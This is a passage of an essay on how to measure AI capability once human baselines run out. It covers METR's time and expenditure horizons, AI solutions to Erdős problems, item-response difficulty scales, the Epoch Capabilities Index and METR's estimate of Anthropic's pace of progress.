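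The age of these problems doesn't indicate how hard they are for Astra either. Problem 1 dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems, yet Astra disproved it twice while failing at dozens of newer ones.

Hours spent on failed attempts seem closer to METR's unit, because they at least measure work. Nobody recorded them for the Erdős problems, but suppose that 40 mathematicians each spent 250 hours on problem 548, or 10,000 hours in all, and that every hour had the same small chance of success. If the average time to a solution were below about 3,300 hours, the chance of 10,000 hours without a solution would be less than 5%. The failures therefore set a lower limit on the task's length but no upper limit. With no successes, the best-fitting length is infinite, as is the best-fitting horizon for an agent that never fails.

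Adding up the hours is also doubtful. Forty people who try the same obvious approach and get stuck at the same point have learned little more than one of them would have. Some of the hours were successful, since mathematicians proved the conjecture in many special cases. The total also partly reflects fame, because a famous problem attracts more hours than an equally hard obscure one.

The third substitute is an estimate of how long success would have taken, which METR already uses for most of its long tasks. *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's announcement of the Open Problems set, reports such estimates from the mathematicians who contributed the problems. They guessed how long the person best able to solve each problem would need to work on it full time to have a 50% chance of solving it. Their answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and they generally stressed that these guesses might be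 "no better than noise".

An estimate has the right unit, hours of one person's work. But it refers to the single best mathematician for the problem and allows for failure, whereas METR times several skilled contractors and averages only successes. It is also nearly impossible to check. METR can test a guess about an eight-hour task by paying someone to do it, but a guess about an open problem can be tested only when a person solves it, and nobody can try the problem fresh once an AI's proof is public. Hindsight then distorts any new guess. Adamczewski and Bloom call Astra's proof of problem 548 surprisingly short and elegant. A mathematician who has read it may think a few weeks would have been enough, though in 2025 the same person might have said ten years.

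One solved problem from the Open Problems set has figures for all three substitutes. In 2019, the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson published a conjecture about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. They could not prove it then or in several later attempts, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. AI solved it in 2026. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* gives Brian's estimates of how many people had tried the problem and how long an expert would need.

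| Substitute | What is known | As one person's working time |
|---|---|---|
| Years open | 2019 to 2026 | about 14,000 hours |
| Hours spent failing | 5–10 serious attempts of unknown length | 1,000–2,000 hours, if each took 200 |
| Estimated time to succeed | 1–3 months | 167–501 hours |

The largest of these lengths is 84 times the smallest, or more than six doublings. At four months per doubling, that is over two years of AI progress.

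The agent's horizon depends on the length chosen for the task. Astra solved problem 548 in one of three attempts. Under METR's logistic formula with β = 1, a success rate of a third puts the 50% horizon at half the task's length. If the task's length is the 64 years the problem stood open, Astra's horizon is 32 working years. If we guess three months instead, the horizon is six weeks.

### Which long tasks are hard

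People have left tasks undone for very different reasons, sometimes only because they haven't spent the time. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, another well-known Erdős problem, with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a Lean version of the proof ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof uses. A person who wrote 100 correct lines a day would need about 48 years to write it.

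That length is meaningful because researchers could time people on a sample of the pieces and multiply, much as they could with the million squarings. But the 18 pages were the hard part. The 1.2 million lines only made the task longer, and because Lean catches mistakes, adding more lines would hardly make it harder for an agent.

Other tasks are too big for any one person. The classification of the finite simple groups, which sorted the basic building blocks of a branch of algebra, took about a hundred mathematicians several decades and fills more than 10,000 pages. No individual completion time exists for it, but the team's time can be measured in two ways. Person-hours measure the total work, and elapsed decades measure how long it took the people who happened to join. Both depend on the team as well as the mathematics, because a group of a thousand would have finished sooner but spent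 more hours keeping each other informed.

Longer tasks of this kind tend to be harder because more pieces have to fit together. But part of the difficulty is specific to human teams, so a task may be much easier for copies of one agent than its person-hours would imply.

Tasks that people may never complete can't be ordered by how long they take people. Suppose one conjecture needs 300 years of a good mathematician's work and another needs an idea that no person would ever have. Every attempt at either has failed, so nobody can tell which is which. If an AI solves one of them, that still doesn't show whether a person could have. Problem 548 might have seemed to be in this group until its proof appeared, but the proof is short, which suggests that people could have found it.

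It is also getting harder to say whether a person did a task. Since September, Epoch AI has had a separate label for Open Problems that people solved with AI in an instrumental but not autonomous role. The time such a team takes is not a human baseline in METR's sense. As mathematicians come to use AI for most of their work, unaided times may become rare even for problems that people solve.

METR's time horizon covers only tasks that people can do, so completing tasks no human can would not by itself make an AI's horizon infinite. A commenter on a post by Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions the argument that the horizon will have to become infinite because AI will eventually do such tasks, but suspects that this has more to do with the measurement than with skill. An agent can solve a problem that no person has solved and still fail at ordinary work.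 OpenAI's agents, for example, often fail at the company's research assignments.

### Difficulty inferred from AI results

One way around the missing human times is to infer how hard each task is from which AIs succeed at it. In October, Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory to turn human time into difficulty for AI. The same theory works without any human time if each task simply gets its own difficulty d and each agent its own ability a:

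log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d

Suppose all tasks in an old suite are equally difficult. Agent A succeeds on 50% of them and agent B on 88%, which puts B two units above A. On a new, harder suite, B succeeds on 12% of the tasks and a third agent, C, on 50%. C is then two units above B and four above A, and the formula predicts that A would succeed on about 2% of the new tasks. The calculation uses no human data, so it would still work if every task in the new suite were an open problem, and the scale stays defined after agents surpass people at everything.

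Each additional unit of ability on this scale multiplies the odds of success on any task by about 2.7. But the zero is arbitrary, because adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. The scale can show that C is more able than A, but not that C could do a week of somebody's work.

It also needs tasks of intermediate difficulty, as METR's horizon does. In Epoch AI's benchmark run on the Erdős problems, all five models failed 66 of the 68, so the best-fitting difficulty of each of those 66 is infinite. The four models that solved nothing have no finite ability estimate either. Once a proof of an open problem is public, it can enter the training data of later models, so Epoch AI plans to compare models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended. That leaves fewer shared tasks for comparing old agents with new ones.

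More importantly, a measure that does without human time has no outside check on what difficulty means. Nguyen and Fithian compared human times with AI results and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AIs. On a scale made only from AI results, a task counts as hard because AIs fail at it. Finding a button on a cluttered website could rank as harder than proving a theorem, with no sign of a problem in the data.

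The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same approach to whole benchmarks and combines a model's scores on many of them into one number. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Other models have gained only 6 points a year. The index moves in a fairly straight line, which makes it convenient for forecasting, and it can be converted into human time. Naam reports that in METR's data, about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months.

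Using Anthropic's own version of the index, Todd has estimated that the best models can complete tasks that would take a person 30 to 40 hours. The estimate doesn't require timing anyone on a task that long, but it assumes that the rule, which comes from the models METR measured, also holds for stronger ones. The rule always gives a finite horizon, even for a model 100 points higher, whose horizon would be 20 doublings longer, or about a million times as long. If a human-level agent has an unbounded horizon, the rule has to fail somewhere before human level, and the index alone can't show where.

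According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, both the index and METR's horizon began to grow faster in 2024, the index by 90% in April and the horizon by 40% in October. But both measures rely mostly on tests that a program can score, and AI companies train heavily on that kind of work. This shared bias could have produced both accelerations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the measures were independent.

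In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), one mathematician argues that progress on the open problems "will not be captured by a single number". The mathematician would ask whether a proof's methods are new and whether they solve other problems. The mathematician also expects that a solution's importance may take years or decades to become clear, which is too late to count in an index.

### The expenditure horizon

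Horizons could also be measured in money. In a July note, METR (2026) proposes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which spending on an agent and spending on people produce the same improvement. An agent produces more improvement than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Interviews with two of them suggested that a further 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave several AI models more than $10,000 each and had them start from the March 2026 record. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. The speed-ups that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of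 about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, which notes that METR had not tested the newest models.

The horizon depends mostly on where the agent stops finding improvements. If an agent finds a 1.2% improvement with its first $500 and nothing afterwards, and people spend $2,500 for each 1%, the agent's horizon is 1.2 × $2,500 = $3,000. If the agent cost half as much to run, it would reach 1.2% after $250, but its horizon would still be $3,000. If people cost twice as much, its horizon would double to $6,000 although the agent hadn't changed. METR expects comparisons between agents to hold even if the estimate of human cost is wrong, because the error affects all agents alike.

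METR uses a model of apple picking to explain why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly, leaving none for a second run. People pick more slowly but can reach higher branches, so they overtake the agent as the budget grows.

This measure uses more of the evidence than a time horizon does. A run that improves training by 0.9% counts for more than one that improves it by 0.1%, whereas a pass mark of 1% would fail both. The measure also includes the cost of the agent's experiments, which made up 70–90% of the spending in most of METR's runs. METR's time horizon leaves out the agent's spending, and this omission matters more as agents keep improving with larger budgets.

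But the expenditure horizon fails when a replacement for human time is most needed. As METR acknowledges, the two curves cross only if the agent's returns shrink faster than people's. An agent that starts ahead and whose returns shrink no faster stays ahead at every budget, so it has no expenditure horizon. The human-relative horizon fails in the same way when an agent starts ahead and its success curve is no steeper than people's. METR would then report the agent's returns directly, for example as dollars per 1% of improvement. That measure is defined whatever people can do, but it doesn't compare the agent with them.

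The method also needs a score that rises gradually. A conjecture is either solved or not, and before August 2026 people had not solved problem 74 at any level of spending, so there is no human curve for the agent's curve to cross. The cost per solution can still be calculated. Epoch AI's benchmark run cost about $20,000 and solved two problems, or about $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and solved five, or more than $44,000 each. Calculating these figures doesn't require a human baseline, but they depend on the choice of problems and on prices as well as on ability. Astra disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run, and the solution would have counted towards its score if it had cost $300 instead of $405, so a price cut could have raised the score without any change to the model.

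### The pace of AI progress

A third approach measures how fast AI is improving rather than how capable it is. METR did this for Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, with access to the company's internal data and staff. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages of the report that Zvi quotes. METR's overall estimate, which also draws on other evidence, is that the pace of improvement has doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

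This measure counts progress in years at the earlier rate, and Anthropic made nearly two years' worth in twelve months. Unlike the index itself, the measure doesn't depend on the scale's arbitrary zero or point size. If the index rose by 10 points a year before and 19 after, doubling every score gives 20 and 38, and the ratio is still 1.9. Moving the zero doesn't change it either. But the ratio is only valid if every point represents the same amount of real improvement. If a point near the top of the index represented half as much as a point lower down, the true ratio would be 0.95, meaning progress had not sped up. METR's chart of horizons needs a similar assumption about doublings.

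Toby Ord estimates a smaller speed-up from the scores, by a factor of about 1.4. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, explains that he allows for the much larger training run behind Anthropic's Mythos model, since such an increase usually brings a one-time jump. METR had repeated its calculation with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version still gave a factor of about two. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller compared with its competitors' progress than with its own past progress, so some of it may have been catching up.

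Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists caveats from METR itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate the improvement in other work. The reference period could also have been unusually slow.

Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential data that could speed up other AI developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, which METR concedes they must do more than is ideal. METR publishes its analysis code and data for time horizons, which allowed Nguyen and Fithian to reanalyse them. A measure of pace could in principle be just as open, but the best data for it belong to competing companies.

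A measure of pace is useful for setting rules because it needs no human baselines. Anthropic has committed to take specific security and monitoring steps by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company put the speed-up below a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private data, but the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 was too wide to determine whether the company had crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has.

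The ratio stays defined after agents surpass people, provided that the index still has tasks that the best models sometimes fail. METR's finding about the cause is less secure. To attribute about 80% of the speed-up to AI, METR had to judge how fast Anthropic would have advanced without AI, and some researchers already used AI during the reference period. If AI comes to do most of the research, no company will be working at an unaided human pace, and the period used for comparison will be further in the past each year. Staff estimates are a poor substitute. In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

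An employer also can't tell from the pace of progress what an agent can do alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. A company deciding whether to give an agent a three-week project would learn more from a rough estimate in human hours than from a precise measure of its developer's pace of progress.
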